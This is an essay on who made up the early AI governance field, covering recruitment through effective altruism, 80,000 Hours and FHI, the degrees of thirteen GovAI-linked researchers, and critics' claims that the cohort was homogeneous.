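# Who Built the Early AI Governance Field: Demographics, Training and Outlook

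## The early AI governance community and the charge against it

AI governance is the study and design of the rules, institutions and agreements that steer how people build and use AI. Dafoe's lecture slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (2019), define governance as the processes by which people make and implement decisions, and list norms, policies and institutions as well as laws. The neighbouring field of AI safety deals with the technical problem of how to build systems that behave safely.

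Research on governing advanced AI, meaning systems far more capable than those of the time, began on a small scale in the mid-2010s. Many of the first researchers came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good and encourages people to choose careers accordingly. Critics have since described the group as young, mostly male, trained in philosophy and economics, and alike in outlook, and said it lacked people who knew law, government or particular regions of the world. The criticism matters in practice because the group had a large influence for its size. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) credits its 2018 research agenda with helping to define the field, and reports that its alumni have moved into government, think tanks and the AI companies DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

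### The institutes and their main funder

Much of the early work took place at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. Its researchers came from disciplines such as philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics. In his insider history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls three salaried researchers besides the director in the first years and about 40 staff at the peak, shortly before the pandemic. Existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, was a central subject throughout. Concern with such risks often goes together with longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. FHI and the effective altruism movement developed side by side in Oxford. By Sandberg's account, the movement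 took up FHI's ideas about existential risk, while FHI chose topics partly by asking, as effective altruists do, where its own extra effort would make the most difference.

AI became a main subject at FHI while Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the dangers of machines that surpass human intelligence. Allan Dafoe, a scholar of international politics, joined in 2017 to set up the Governance of AI Program, which grew into the institute's largest team. GovAI traces its origins to that programme and to a 2016 Yale research group. Dafoe founded the centre under its present name in 2018, and it left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent non-profit. FHI closed in April 2024, after Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had declined to renew the remaining contracts.

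The field's largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, which operated as Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It says it has directed more than $4 billion to all causes since 2014, and that it works closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, though Sandberg notes that much of the second grant stayed unspent because the faculty restricted hiring. It later recommended a grant of $2,537,600 over two years for GovAI, partly to develop a "talent pipeline" of newcomers. The money went through the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations.

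### Who counts as a founder

The founding cohort consists of the researchers who worked on the governance of advanced AI between about 2014 and 2021, mostly at a few institutes concerned with catastrophic risk. Others were also working on AI policy during this period. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, mentions several government efforts in *Artificial Intelligence Law and Policy* (2017), including four White House workshops on AI in the summer of 2016, the first hearings on the subject in both houses of the US Congress, a European Commission committee on robotics and AI law, and a Robot Policy Office in Japan. The roadmap in Calo's *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, published in December 2017, begins with justice and equity, including the use of AI in decisions that greatly affect people's lives, and then covers the use of force.

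Other outsiders held different views. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (2017) opposes precautionary regulation because it could hold back AI development. Political scientists and other scholars took up the subject in their own journals, and by 2022 there was enough of this work for a special issue, which *Governing AI* (Büthe, Djeffal and colleagues, 2022) introduces.

AI ethics researchers were a larger group still. They study harms that deployed systems already cause, such as unfair treatment by automated decisions, and draw on critical theory and the social study of science. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted papers from twelve AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and found 2,959 purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety. The wider public argument divides along similar lines. *The Stories We Govern By*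 (2025) distinguishes people who warn of existential risk from accelerationists, who see regulation as a threat to innovation, and from critical scholars, who put surveillance, labour exploitation and racial bias first. A sample of "AI governance" that included all these camps would hardly be uniform in outlook. The founding cohort belongs mostly to the camp that warns of existential risk, and some writers now use a separate name for its line of work. Maas (2023), in *Advanced AI governance*, describes an "advanced AI governance" community that has become established.

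Even within that community, who counts as a member is open to dispute, and the answer to the critics depends on it. The most obvious test is employment. In its annual report for 2019, GovAI counted a core team of seven researchers and a further 16 affiliates and collaborators. One appointment changes any percentage for the core team by 14 points, or by about four if the affiliates and collaborators are included. Counting people who contributed intellectually gives a larger group. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, the field's first research agenda, thanks about forty people for comments and related work. They include Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, the machine-learning researchers Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Including Danzig makes it harder to say that the cohort had no experience of government.

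Funding is a poor test of who belongs to the community the critics have in mind, because a list of grant recipients would include many people outside it. Muehlhauser explains in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* that Open Philanthropy cared most about "transformative AI", software with an impact at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution, but that relatively few people in AI governance shared this focus. Open Philanthropy therefore also supported grantees who had no interest in transformative AI if their work seemed likely to help.

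Defining the cohort by motive has the opposite problem. If the cohort is the people who entered the field out of concern for the very long-term future, its members shared a moral outlook by definition. The charge that they shared an outlook can be tested only if the group is defined by something else, such as employment or authorship.

### Four kinds of likeness

Critics often use "homogeneous" to mean several things at once. A group's members can be alike in demographics, academic training, moral and political outlook, or personal networks. Each is a separate factual claim that needs its own evidence.

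A demographic analysis would need the age, gender, ethnicity and national origin of the people in the cohort, along with the same figures for a suitable comparison group. The choice of comparison group strongly affects the conclusion. Suppose that seven in ten members were men. Men would be clearly overrepresented relative to the general population, but they might not be relative to doctoral students in philosophy and economics, fields with more men than women. In that case, the cause would lie more in where the institutes looked for candidates than in whom they chose.

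Academic training is easier to check, since researchers publish their degrees, but it still has to be coded. Carrick Flynn, an early member of the governance team, came to FHI with a law degree from Yale and at first volunteered for low-level office tasks. He would be recorded as a lawyer in a count of degrees, but might not be in a count of people who had practised or taught law. Similarity in training also does not establish a gap in expertise. A team consisting only of political scientists may cover China, Brussels and Washington quite well, and there may be nobody who has ever drafted a regulation among ten people with ten different degrees. To show a gap, a critic has to name the knowledge that the work required and show that nobody in the group had it.

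Claims about people's outlook need answers from the people themselves. A job at an institute concerned with existential risk is weak evidence of someone's moral philosophy, and weaker evidence of how that person votes. People who share a moral priority can also disagree about which laws would serve it. Dafoe wrote the 2018 agenda for readers "who prioritize addressing extreme stakes", and named effective altruists as an example, so there was clearly some agreement on ends. There was much less certainty about means. Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in this area, could not say whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would lower the risk of catastrophe or raise it, for instance by favouring countries with weaker safety standards.

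Likeness in networks concerns who works with, hires and funds whom. Roytburg and Miller provide an example of good evidence on this, although they study AI research in general. They began with 102,329 conference papers and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They mapped which authors had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. In that network, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within safety or within ethics. Shuffling the labels or rewiring the links at random did not produce so strong a separation. About 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two sides.

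The finding is only indirect evidence about the founding cohort. In the network, 51 per cent of authors had published work that matched both vocabularies, so the two camps overlap more than the headline figure suggests. Conference papers also leave out the reports and opinion pieces in which early governance researchers did much of their publishing. Some of their conference papers went to venues outside AI safety. GovAI, for example, had six papers accepted for the 2020 meeting of AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. A better test for the cohort would add records of hiring, grants and board seats to co-authorship. The Transformer article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* raises a related worry about the technical side. It describes how researchers concerned with existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, and suggests that they may have given up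 some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks.

The four claims are separate, but one cause can make a field's members alike in several ways. Sandberg reports that FHI's place within the Faculty of Philosophy made it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from other disciplines. He says the university's preference for conventional academic careers, which in practice meant postdoctoral researchers from elite universities, also disadvantaged minorities and in some cases blocked the hiring of people from under-represented groups. If that is right, the same appointment rules narrowed both the training and the demographics of the staff. Sandberg's account comes from one side of a long dispute with the faculty, and he concedes that his history is not unbiased. Critics and defenders could check whether GovAI's staff became more varied after it left the university in 2021.

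### Counting people without a census

Nobody has taken a census of the founding cohort, so writers on the subject rely on substitutes, each covering a somewhat different set of people. The EA Survey, a recurring, self-selected survey of people in effective altruism, has many respondents, but most of them have never worked on AI governance. Surveys of technical AI safety researchers are closer in subject, but that field recruits heavily from computer science. Staff lists cover the right people and usually give their degrees, but omit age, politics and the affiliates who did part of the work. Fellowship records cover newcomers, and it matters whether one counts applicants or those admitted. GovAI's first fellowship, in 2019, drew more than 250 applications for five places.

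The closest thing to a list of the population is a survey from October and November 2022, described in *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023). Open Philanthropy commissioned the project, and the think tank Rethink Priorities sent the questionnaire to 229 people it had reason to think were knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance. Of these, 107 replied. The questions dealt with strategy: how humanity might manage the arrival of transformative AI, which of 53 intermediate goals deserved funding, how likely an existential catastrophe from AI was, and when such AI might arrive. The answers can therefore inform claims about outlook, but not about gender or degrees. The survey also took place after the founding period, when newer entrants had joined.

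A survey of a whole movement can mislead about a small group within it. Suppose a movement has 2,000 members, of whom 1,400 are men and 50 work on AI governance. A survey of every member finds that 70 per cent are men, and a writer with no other data uses that figure for the governance group. But the survey result would be the same if the group were all men, all women or any mix of the two. A larger sample would not help, because the survey already covers everyone and its figure is correct for the movement as a whole.

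The figure would apply to governance researchers only if they resembled the rest of the movement, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. Policy work attracts people with particular degrees and career plans, and employers choose among them. A survey could ask respondents about their jobs and report the governance researchers separately, but the sample would be small. If a third of the 50 replied, the result would rest on about 17 people, and one more reply from a man or a woman could move it by several percentage points.

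## How effective altruism supplied the first recruits, 2014 to 2018

When FHI began hiring people to work on AI governance, there was no established way into the subject. In Anderljung and Garfinkel's *Fireside Chat*, Ben Garfinkel of GovAI recalls that around 2016 almost nobody was thinking about its long-term problems. His colleague Markus Anderljung, who spent much of his time on the centre's recruitment, adds that the field had since failed to build institutions with clear pathways for newcomers. Effective altruism already had a forum, student groups, conferences and a careers service, and these became the field's recruitment pipeline, taking people from first contact to a job.

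### From first contact to a job

Most recruits who have described their route came to effective altruism before AI. Anderljung got involved as a university student in about 2011, spent some years in management consulting and ran Effective Altruism Sweden before applying to GovAI, one of several organisations where he thought his skills would help. Garfinkel was having doubts about a career in the philosophy of physics when he became interested in effective altruism. Dafoe happened to be looking for researchers at the time, and Garfinkel worked as a research assistant for about a year alongside a job at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Garfinkel says a good part of the movement's concern with the long term was already about AI by 2016, after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program.

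Rethink Priorities' *How people get involved in EA* reports on the 2020 EA Survey, which covered the movement as a whole. It found that 16.3 per cent of respondents first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew and 12.8 per cent from 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. Just over half said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved.

80,000 Hours also offered coaching that could turn a general interest into a career plan. It operated independently but was legally part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Open Philanthropy supplied half of the money it raised in 2017. According to its *Annual review December 2017* (80,000 Hours, 2017), staff listed "priority paths", published articles and podcasts on how to enter them, and invited readers to apply for coaching. They picked roughly the top fifth of applicants, asked them to write out their plans, and spoke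 to each of them on Skype for 30 to 60 minutes. Then they introduced people to specialists and pointed them to particular jobs and sources of funding.

In September 2017 the website had 162,640 visitors, of whom about 3,000 spent at least five minutes on a profile of a career or a problem. The charity received 225 applications for coaching and coached 41 people. The staff expected about eight of them to make a major career change within 18 months, across all its causes. AI policy accounted for only a few such changes. The review describes five people who had turned towards it that year, two in government and three at leading universities, where they were already working with Dafoe or other researchers in the field. Five is a small number, but Dafoe's whole group had only about a dozen people at the time.

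Potential recruits also met researchers at conferences. Of the 274 most promising coaching candidates in 2017, 62 came through EA Global, the movement's conference series, and 132 through appeals on the website. Dafoe's list of *Select Recorded Talks* includes talks at the Boston and London conferences that year. In Wiblin and Harris's podcast episode *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (2018), Dafoe said he had just had lunch after the London talk with a table full of talented people who wanted to know how they could contribute. Asked how newcomers could get started, he replied that in part it "looks like sending an email to someone", and suggested Carrick Flynn.

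Cullen O'Keefe's path through all these stages is the best documented. In *I'm Cullen O'Keefe, a policy researcher at OpenAI*, O'Keefe mentions leading effective altruism groups at Harvard while studying law there. According to 80,000 Hours' *Annual Review* for 2018, O'Keefe was planning either to "earn to give" (take a well-paid job and donate much of the salary) or to work on environmental or prison law. In 2017 O'Keefe applied for advice. The adviser suggested AI policy and made introductions to several people in the field, which led to an internship and a job offer at GovAI, and then a post on OpenAI's policy team. Michael Page, also a lawyer, discovered effective altruism through press coverage and gave up earning to give after reading an 80,000 Hours article. Page later held a management job at the Centre for Effective Altruism, an advisory post at OpenAI and a fellowship at CSET, a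 new think tank on AI policy.

80,000 Hours chose these cases to show donors what its work had achieved, and it acknowledges that many of the people it counts might have made the same move anyway. There is no census of the founding cohort, so the share that came this way is unknown. At least two of the first people to join FHI's governance work took other routes. Miles Brundage, whom FHI hired in 2016 as a policy research fellow, had worked on energy policy in Washington and was finishing a doctorate on the social side of science and technology. Dafoe had been interested in AI since he was an undergraduate and had planned to start working on it once he had tenure. Because of AlphaGo, he decided he could not wait and contacted Bostrom. These few careers suggest, though only weakly, that effective altruism supplied a larger share of the junior staff than of the people who directed them.

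### Flynn's post of September 2017

The most detailed account from the recruiters' side is Flynn's *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 27 September 2017. It is now labelled "No longer endorsed", without explanation, so it is evidence of what a recruiter thought at the time, not of Flynn's present views. Flynn had been FHI's main recruiter for more than a year and was managing its AI strategy programme, but wrote in a personal capacity. Twelve people, including Dafoe, Brundage, Garfinkel and Muehlhauser, commented on drafts, but Flynn warned readers not to take their help as endorsement.

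The post addressed "EAs and other altruistic types" who already wanted to work on AI because of its potential effect on the future. It mainly argued that the field was bottlenecked by what Flynn called disentanglement research, a "squishy made-up term" for clarifying questions in an area whose concepts, questions and methods are not yet properly defined. Flynn's examples of entangled subjects included arms races, the openness of research and the design of institutions to govern advanced AI. In an endnote, Garfinkel gave a more concrete example. Advanced AI might arrive through steady improvement or a sudden jump, and a policy that helps in one case might do nothing in the other. Researchers lacked a good map of the possible scenarios, which would let them say which policies suited each one.

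Flynn expected disentanglement to come first, producing questions that ordinary researchers could tackle. Their answers would lead to recommendations, and only then could large numbers of people work on putting policy into practice. Acting sooner was risky because early choices are hard to undo. Passing a law is difficult if you recently lobbied for its opposite, and an arms race is easier to start than to stop. Flynn thought only three recommendations were safe to make to governments at that point: fund safety research, commit to the common good and avoid arms races. Flynn tentatively added a fourth, for joint research projects between governments.

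Flynn believed that talent for disentanglement was rare, did not reliably accompany other abilities, and was very hard to spot in advance. The only good sign was previous experience of such work, which few people had. FHI also needed administrators and managers, and had four operations jobs to fill within months. Most of the post's readers, however able, would therefore have to wait. Flynn advised them to build up their skills and seek positions of influence, especially in the US federal government, so that they could act quickly when the direction became clear. Flynn also advised them to go to effective altruism meet-ups and conferences, even when inconvenient, and hoped that AI strategy and policy would become "a sub-community within EA and a strong self-reinforcing career network".

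The post also contained a list of other expertise that would be "especially helpful":

- Mandarin, Chinese politics or the Chinese machine-learning community
- international relations, including international law, the design of institutions and the history of transformative technologies
- high-level experience in policy, diplomacy or defence
- forecasting, of technology and other things
- quantitative social science, such as economics or the analysis of survey data
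- law or policy

Flynn, FHI's main recruiter, knew in 2017 about the needs that critics would later accuse the field of overlooking. He ranked them below disentanglement, but still urged anyone with relevant knowledge to get in touch, even people who did not want to leave their jobs or work at FHI.

Posting on the Effective Altruism Forum made a good response less likely, because a former diplomat or a scholar of Chinese politics had little reason to read it. Flynn tried to reach such people mainly by asking readers to encourage suitable friends. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) also had more open ways to recruit. When it announced the Governance of AI Program, it said that it was always interested in hiring "top-flight researchers and administrators", and Flynn's post mentioned two advertised research jobs, though their deadline was two days away. Even a wider search might not have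 been enough, because Oxford, by Sandberg's account, made it hard to appoint senior people from other disciplines.

### What readers objected to

The most substantial objection in the replies was that the field might need people with high-level experience of governments, companies and academic communities more than it needed conceptual work. Flynn had quoted Jade Leung, another early researcher, whose suggestions for useful disentanglement included breaking a future scenario down into hypotheses that do not overlap and together cover every possibility. A commenter with experience of the medical establishment doubted that this would work for AI strategy, because so much depends on those institutions. If ten smart effective altruists drew up such a list about medicine, the commenter wrote, they would "hallucinate some nonsense" that someone with years in the field could refute in minutes. The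 commenter argued that complex organisations have to be learned from the bottom up and that, as people with the right experience were hard to find, newcomers could spend their time working inside the institutions.

Flynn also wanted people to enter government, so the two agreed on much of the practical advice. But Flynn saw a government job mainly as a position from which to act later, once researchers had worked out a strategy, while the commenter saw it as the way to learn enough to have a strategy at all. The commenter's objection is strongest for questions about how a ministry or a company would respond to a proposal, and weaker for Garfinkel's question about sudden or gradual progress, where nobody had experience of anything similar.

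Another commenter asked why the plan was to help effective altruists discover AI strategy when outside experts already had knowledge that would take the movement years to acquire, and pointed out that professors hold office hours. The reply proposed several small teams, each with a deep-learning expert, a venture capitalist, a game theorist, a policy specialist, a historian and one effective altruist, to see whether the teams independently reached the same conclusions. It also suggested that the prestige of figures such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky made people in the movement less willing to put forward their own ideas.

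A third reader, who claimed inside knowledge of Washington, disagreed with the consensus that AI strategists should wait. Think tanks there were already hiring for AI work, and China had published a national strategy. The reader argued that if the strategists held back, other people would make the policy with less thought and gain the influence that comes from arriving early.

Several readers could not tell what disentanglement research was. One had searched FHI's website for the word, found nothing, and asked for three examples and a list of open questions. Another complained that the post announced a shortage and then discouraged nearly everyone from helping. This reader suggested that FHI mark a written test, a page or two on an ill-defined question, so that people without a track record or connections could show what they could do. When someone asked which existing discipline came closest,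 the answer was "really well done analytic philosophy", with the strategist Thomas Schelling and the economist Ronald Coase as further models. Philosophy graduates would have identified with that description more easily than civil servants.

Some readers of Flynn's drafts also had doubts. According to Flynn, they mostly disagreed about how many well-defined questions were left to answer and how much answering them would help. In Wiblin and Harris's interview, Dafoe agreed that disentanglement was the highest priority but thought there was already plenty of "normal science" for specialists in fields such as diplomatic history, international relations and the design of institutions. If he was right, the field had work for outside experts even before the disentanglement was done.

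### The 80,000 Hours career guide

Brundage had given wider advice a few months earlier in *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, which 80,000 Hours published in mid-2017. The guide recommends some familiarity with many disciplines and deep knowledge of at least one. It covers computer science, political science, law, economics, other social sciences, philosophy and security studies, and notes that AI policy had too few experts in security and intelligence. Brundage's view of experience was close to that of the commenter who knew medicine. The guide says there is "no substitute" for working in or around governments or corporations, because people there know how to influence decisions and who matters, and little of this is in books. It suggests the British civil service, political campaigns, work for members of parliament, and US fellowships that place scientists in government.

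The guide's advice on finding a job, however, relies on personal contacts. It advises readers to get to know the right people so they can hear about openings or get a recommendation, and to express interest in organisations that have not listed a vacancy. 80,000 Hours offered to connect readers with AI policy jobs that employers had not yet advertised. The guide describes local effective altruism groups as a place to gain skills and meet like-minded collaborators. Its list of organisations doing serious work on long-term AI policy, which it calls nearly comprehensive, has only eight entries even in an updated version.

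*Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (2017), an interview recorded to accompany the guide, helps to explain the advice. Robert Wiblin, the interviewer and the charity's research director, said he quite often met very capable people who wanted to enter the field, but he did not know where to send them because so few groups were hiring. Much of the latest thinking was also unpublished. Brundage mentioned internal Google Docs, and said the obvious next step after the public reading was to contact the people doing the work. Outsiders could apply for jobs without having seen those documents, but applicants with friends at FHI would have a better idea of what its researchers were debating.

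### Why the institutes recruited this way, and what it cost

The simplest reason effective altruism supplied the first recruits is that few other people took the subject seriously. Brundage estimated in his guide that less than a tenth of work on AI policy dealt with highly capable future systems. Dafoe passed on a story about a doctoral student and supervisor who discovered their shared interest in AI safety only when they met at an AI conference in Puerto Rico. Neither had felt able to mention it before. Recruits from effective altruism usually already thought the subject was important, and many were willing to take a professional risk for it.

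The institutes also had very little capacity to train anyone, and mentors were scarce. Dafoe said that speaking at events and building a community had left his group too little time to write up its ideas. So it made sense to prefer people who already knew the arguments and needed less supervision. Dafoe would look above all for intelligence and drive in a doctoral student, and he thought that people from less useful backgrounds could retrain within a year.

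Trust probably mattered as well. Brundage warns in his guide that people in this field can do harm by mistake, for instance by promoting AI as a strategic weapon and so encouraging an arms race, or by discrediting the subject with sensational claims. An employer who believes this has reason to want colleagues with the same worries, particularly if they will be reading unpublished work. Effective altruists later argued at length about this practice of preferring candidates who already hold the employer's moral goals.

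The main drawback arose because familiar candidates are easier to assess. A manager with one post to fill might have two good candidates. One has spent a summer at the institute, and two colleagues can describe her work. The other has spent ten years in a trade ministry, and nobody at the institute can judge whether she was good at her job. Finding out would take a trial project and several conversations with strangers. Even with no preference for effective altruists, a busy manager will tend to choose the former intern, who will then recommend people she knows for the next vacancy. Flynn's test for disentanglement, a record of having done it before, also favored people already close to the institutes, because they were best placed to have such a record.

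Flynn's start in the FHI office shows how much it helped to be nearby. Flynn flew from the United States at four days' notice to take a three-week temporary contract. Flynn recommended junior operations work as a way to absorb ideas and make contacts, but admitted that a strong CV made this case unusual. One reviewer opposed encouraging highly qualified people to take such jobs in the hope of moving into research, because doing so could make the institution unhealthy. This route also favours people who can travel at short notice for three weeks' work.

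The earlier stages of recruitment had already narrowed the field by age and education. 80,000 Hours aimed its services especially at talented graduates between 20 and 35, and described a typical top applicant as someone who might have studied computer science at one of the world's top 20 universities. In 2017 it spent $11,000 on Facebook advertisements aimed at students and alumni in their twenties from top universities. The advertisements brought in about 3,500 newsletter subscribers but only 13 applications for coaching, and the charity decided not to expand the campaign. In its review of that year, it listed not giving diversity a high enough priority among its mistakes, and reported no progress on the diversity of its own team since 2014.

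This recruitment also hindered the recruits' own development. *The career and the community* (2019), an essay for people in the movement, argues that most effective altruists should spend their first working years building skills and credentials, and that social pressures were pushing new graduates into effective altruism organisations instead. Its author concedes that many of the claims are unsubstantiated. But 80,000 Hours reached a similar view of its own role, and its *Our mistakes* includes a failure to make clear enough that there were high-impact jobs outside the movement's organisations. Flynn and Brundage had both told newcomers to get experience in government. The conferences, introductions and internships led more directly to the institutes, and some people got their formal training only after they had the job. Garfinkel began a doctorate in international relations after several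 years at GovAI. Until then, he said, his highest credential in the area had been "an undergraduate degree in an unrelated field".

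## What the founding researchers had studied, 2018 to 2021

Many of the best-known early researchers worked at GovAI or were affiliated with it, so it is the easiest place to test critics' description of the founding cohort as trained in philosophy and economics. A political scientist, Dafoe, ran GovAI, and its staff included lawyers and specialists on China, although it was part of the philosopher-led FHI until 2021.

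In 2020 GovAI had nine core researchers and 21 affiliates and collaborators, up from seven and 16 in 2019. Many of the affiliates had their main jobs elsewhere, some at OpenAI, DeepMind, GitHub or the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, and others at universities such as Cornell, Virginia and Tampere. GovAI's annual reports list employers but not the subjects people had studied, so a count by subject has to draw on theses, biographies and the researchers' own accounts.

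### The degrees of thirteen researchers

The table below covers GovAI's director, eight other researchers who appear in its annual reports, the two senior visitors of 2020, and two of the earliest staff, Carrick Flynn and Miles Brundage. It classifies each person by the highest degree they had completed or were working towards during the period. International relations counts as political science. A degree counts only if a thesis, a biography or the person's own account names the subject. The table ignores the topics people wrote about, since a philosopher can write about arms control.

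| Researcher | Connection with GovAI | Highest degree, completed or in progress | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Director | PhD in political science, Berkeley | Political science |
| Baobao Zhang | Researcher, later affiliate | PhD in political science, Yale | Political science |
| Ben Garfinkel | Researcher | Doctorate in international relations, Oxford (in progress) | Political science |
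| Carrick Flynn | Founding assistant director, later affiliate | Law degree, Yale | Law |
| Cullen O'Keefe | Researcher, later affiliate | Law degree, Harvard | Law |
| Matthijs Maas | Affiliate | PhD in law, Copenhagen | Law |
| Miles Brundage | Early FHI researcher, later affiliate | Doctorate on the social side of science and technology | Science and technology studies |
| Jade Leung | Director of research and partnerships | Doctorate on the politics of AI, Oxford; department unclear | Unclassified |
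| Jeffrey Ding | Researcher on China | No subject in the annual reports | Unclassified |
| Toby Shevlane | Researcher from 2019 | No subject in the annual reports | Unclassified |
| Carina Prunkl | Affiliate from 2019 | No subject in the annual reports | Unclassified |
| Joslyn Barnhart | Visiting senior research fellow, 2020 | No subject in the annual reports | Unclassified |
| Robert Trager | Visiting senior research fellow, 2020 | No subject in the annual reports | Unclassified |

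Three of the 13 count as political scientists, three as lawyers and one as a scholar of science and technology. None of these seven has a highest degree in philosophy or economics, so even if all six unclassified researchers had doctorates in those subjects, philosophers and economists would still be a minority of the list.

The true number of philosophers is probably much lower than six. Fundación Bankinter's *Jade Leung* says Leung's doctorate was in "AI geopolitics", and the thesis compared how control over aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography changed as each technology matured. Barnhart and Trager held posts at the University of California's San Diego and Los Angeles campuses, and wrote with Dafoe about women's suffrage and war. Ding worked on China's AI strategy. Of the six, Prunkl is the most likely to be a philosopher, having taken a post at Oxford's Ethics in AI Institute and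 organised a course there on the ethics of AI. There is less evidence about Shevlane, whose early papers dealt with whether publishing AI research helps people misuse it.

The source for Dafoe's degree is his political science dissertation, *Resolve, Reputation, and War* (2012), on cultures of honour and leaders' time in office. Zhang lists a doctorate in political science from 2020 and a master's degree in statistics from 2015. Maas's doctorate appears in a staff announcement by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2020), a Cambridge institute.

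The list includes only thirteen people, fewer than half of those GovAI counted in 2020, and prominent authors are more likely to be on it than affiliates who contributed occasionally. A full count might find more economists. For example, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, an affiliate who is not in the table, wrote about economic growth and wages under advanced AI.

The result also depends on which degree is counted. Garfinkel had considered a career in the philosophy of physics before turning to international relations, so a count of everything people had studied would give philosophy a larger share. In a profile listed on the University of Oxford page *Showing articles associated with Allan Dafoe*, Dafoe said the governance programme had brought together political scientists, philosophers, physicists, engineers and lawyers, among others. He did not mention economists. The table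 contains no physicists or engineers. They may be among the people it leaves out, or they may have gone on to higher degrees in other fields.

### Political scientists in a philosopher's institute

The charge fits the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) better than it fits GovAI. The two subjects that critics name are among the four that FHI listed when it described its researchers. GovAI's *About us* lists different approaches for the governance team: international security, the history of technology, law and public opinion. Critics who had all of FHI in mind may have been roughly right about the institute but wrong about its governance researchers.

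FHI never published a breakdown of its staff by discipline, so there is no percentage to compare with the GovAI count. Its doctoral scholarships, which began in 2018, extended well beyond philosophy. Sandberg recalls that the scholars came from nearly every academic division of the university and took degrees in law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology. They were students, however, so their subjects are not evidence that FHI had senior staff in the same fields.

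FHI's website lists nine key papers on AI governance. Bostrom wrote or co-wrote the two from before 2018, and Dafoe wrote or co-wrote six of the seven that followed. The other was an essay by Toby Ord on the development of the atomic bomb. FHI chose the papers itself, and a name on a paper doesn't show who had the main idea. Still, the list suggests that by 2018 Dafoe, a political scientist, had taken over the direction of this work from Bostrom, a philosopher.

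Dafoe also brought in people through academic political science, a second source of recruits alongside effective altruism. Dafoe's publication list includes a 2018 article with Zhang on survey experiment design, a 2019 article with Trager on political parties and international conflict, and a 2021 article on reputation in crises, written with Remco Zwetsloot, who had joined GovAI as a doctoral scholar in 2019. Zhang and Dafoe had both been at Yale, where the research group that preceded GovAI began. In the Future of Life Institute's *Baobao Zhang*, Zhang describes entering the field in 2016 by joining a team that surveyed machine-learning researchers about the pace of progress, then working at the centre in Oxford during the 2017–18 academic year.

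This route could bring in people who had never attended an effective altruism event, although someone could also have come through both this route and the movement. It made the staff more varied in training than the movement's own channels might have. But it drew on one person's professional contacts, so it did less to widen the networks that staff came from.

### Cambridge and Washington

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) grew partly out of FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an FHI administrator, helped set it up in 2012 and became its founding executive director. Both institutes focused on existential risk, but CSER also studied pandemics, environmental collapse and other extreme risks, which gave it reasons to hire from more fields.

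Six researchers joined CSER between May and September 2020, five of them as postdocs. Maas had a doctorate in law, and John Burden was finishing one in computer science at York. Tom Hobson had a background in international relations, security studies and the study of science and technology, and a doctorate from a centre on war and technology at Bath. Alex McLaughlin had held a doctoral scholarship in climate justice at Reading and would work on moral questions involving both global justice and existential risk. Freya Jephcott studied disease outbreaks and worked in the field with Médecins Sans Frontières, and Jess Whittlestone worked on AI ethics and policy. CSER's announcement does not give degree subjects for Jephcott or Whittlestone.

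Nobody in this group has a stated degree in economics, and McLaughlin is the closest to a philosopher. The six were hired in a single summer and may not resemble the whole staff, and only some of them worked on AI. Still, the announcement shows that an institute with a strong interest in existential risk could recruit people from law, security studies and computer science within a few months, so that interest did not by itself restrict hiring to philosophers.

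CSET is harder to use as a comparison because it employed some of the same people. Brookings' *Carrick Flynn* lists him as a research fellow at CSET and a research affiliate at GovAI. Zwetsloot and Helen Toner also had ties to both. Roxanne Heston appears in a photograph from the 2017 launch of Dafoe's programme and by 2019 was writing for CSET about the American AI workforce. Citing GovAI and CSET as two separate examples of narrow training would count these people twice.

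The overlap does not show what the rest of CSET's staff had studied. CSET's early publications dealt with practical questions for the US government, including how to keep skilled AI workers in the country, how to staff the chip industry and how much advantage data gives a military. People with different kinds of degrees could do that work, so the topics do not show how many of the staff had studied each field.

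### What effective altruists had studied

"Trained in philosophy and economics" does not describe the wider movement particularly well either. Gertsch and Barnett (2017) found in *EA Survey 2017 Series* that computer science was the most common field of study, followed by mathematics.

| Field of study, 2017 EA Survey | Per cent |
|---|---|
| Computer science | 18.9 |
| Mathematics | 16.1 |
| Philosophy | 9.9 |
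| Other sciences | 9.2 |
| Social sciences | 8.6 |
| Economics | 8.4 |
| Humanities | 7.1 |
| Engineering | 6.9 |
| Physics | 6.7 |
| Medicine | 2.8 |

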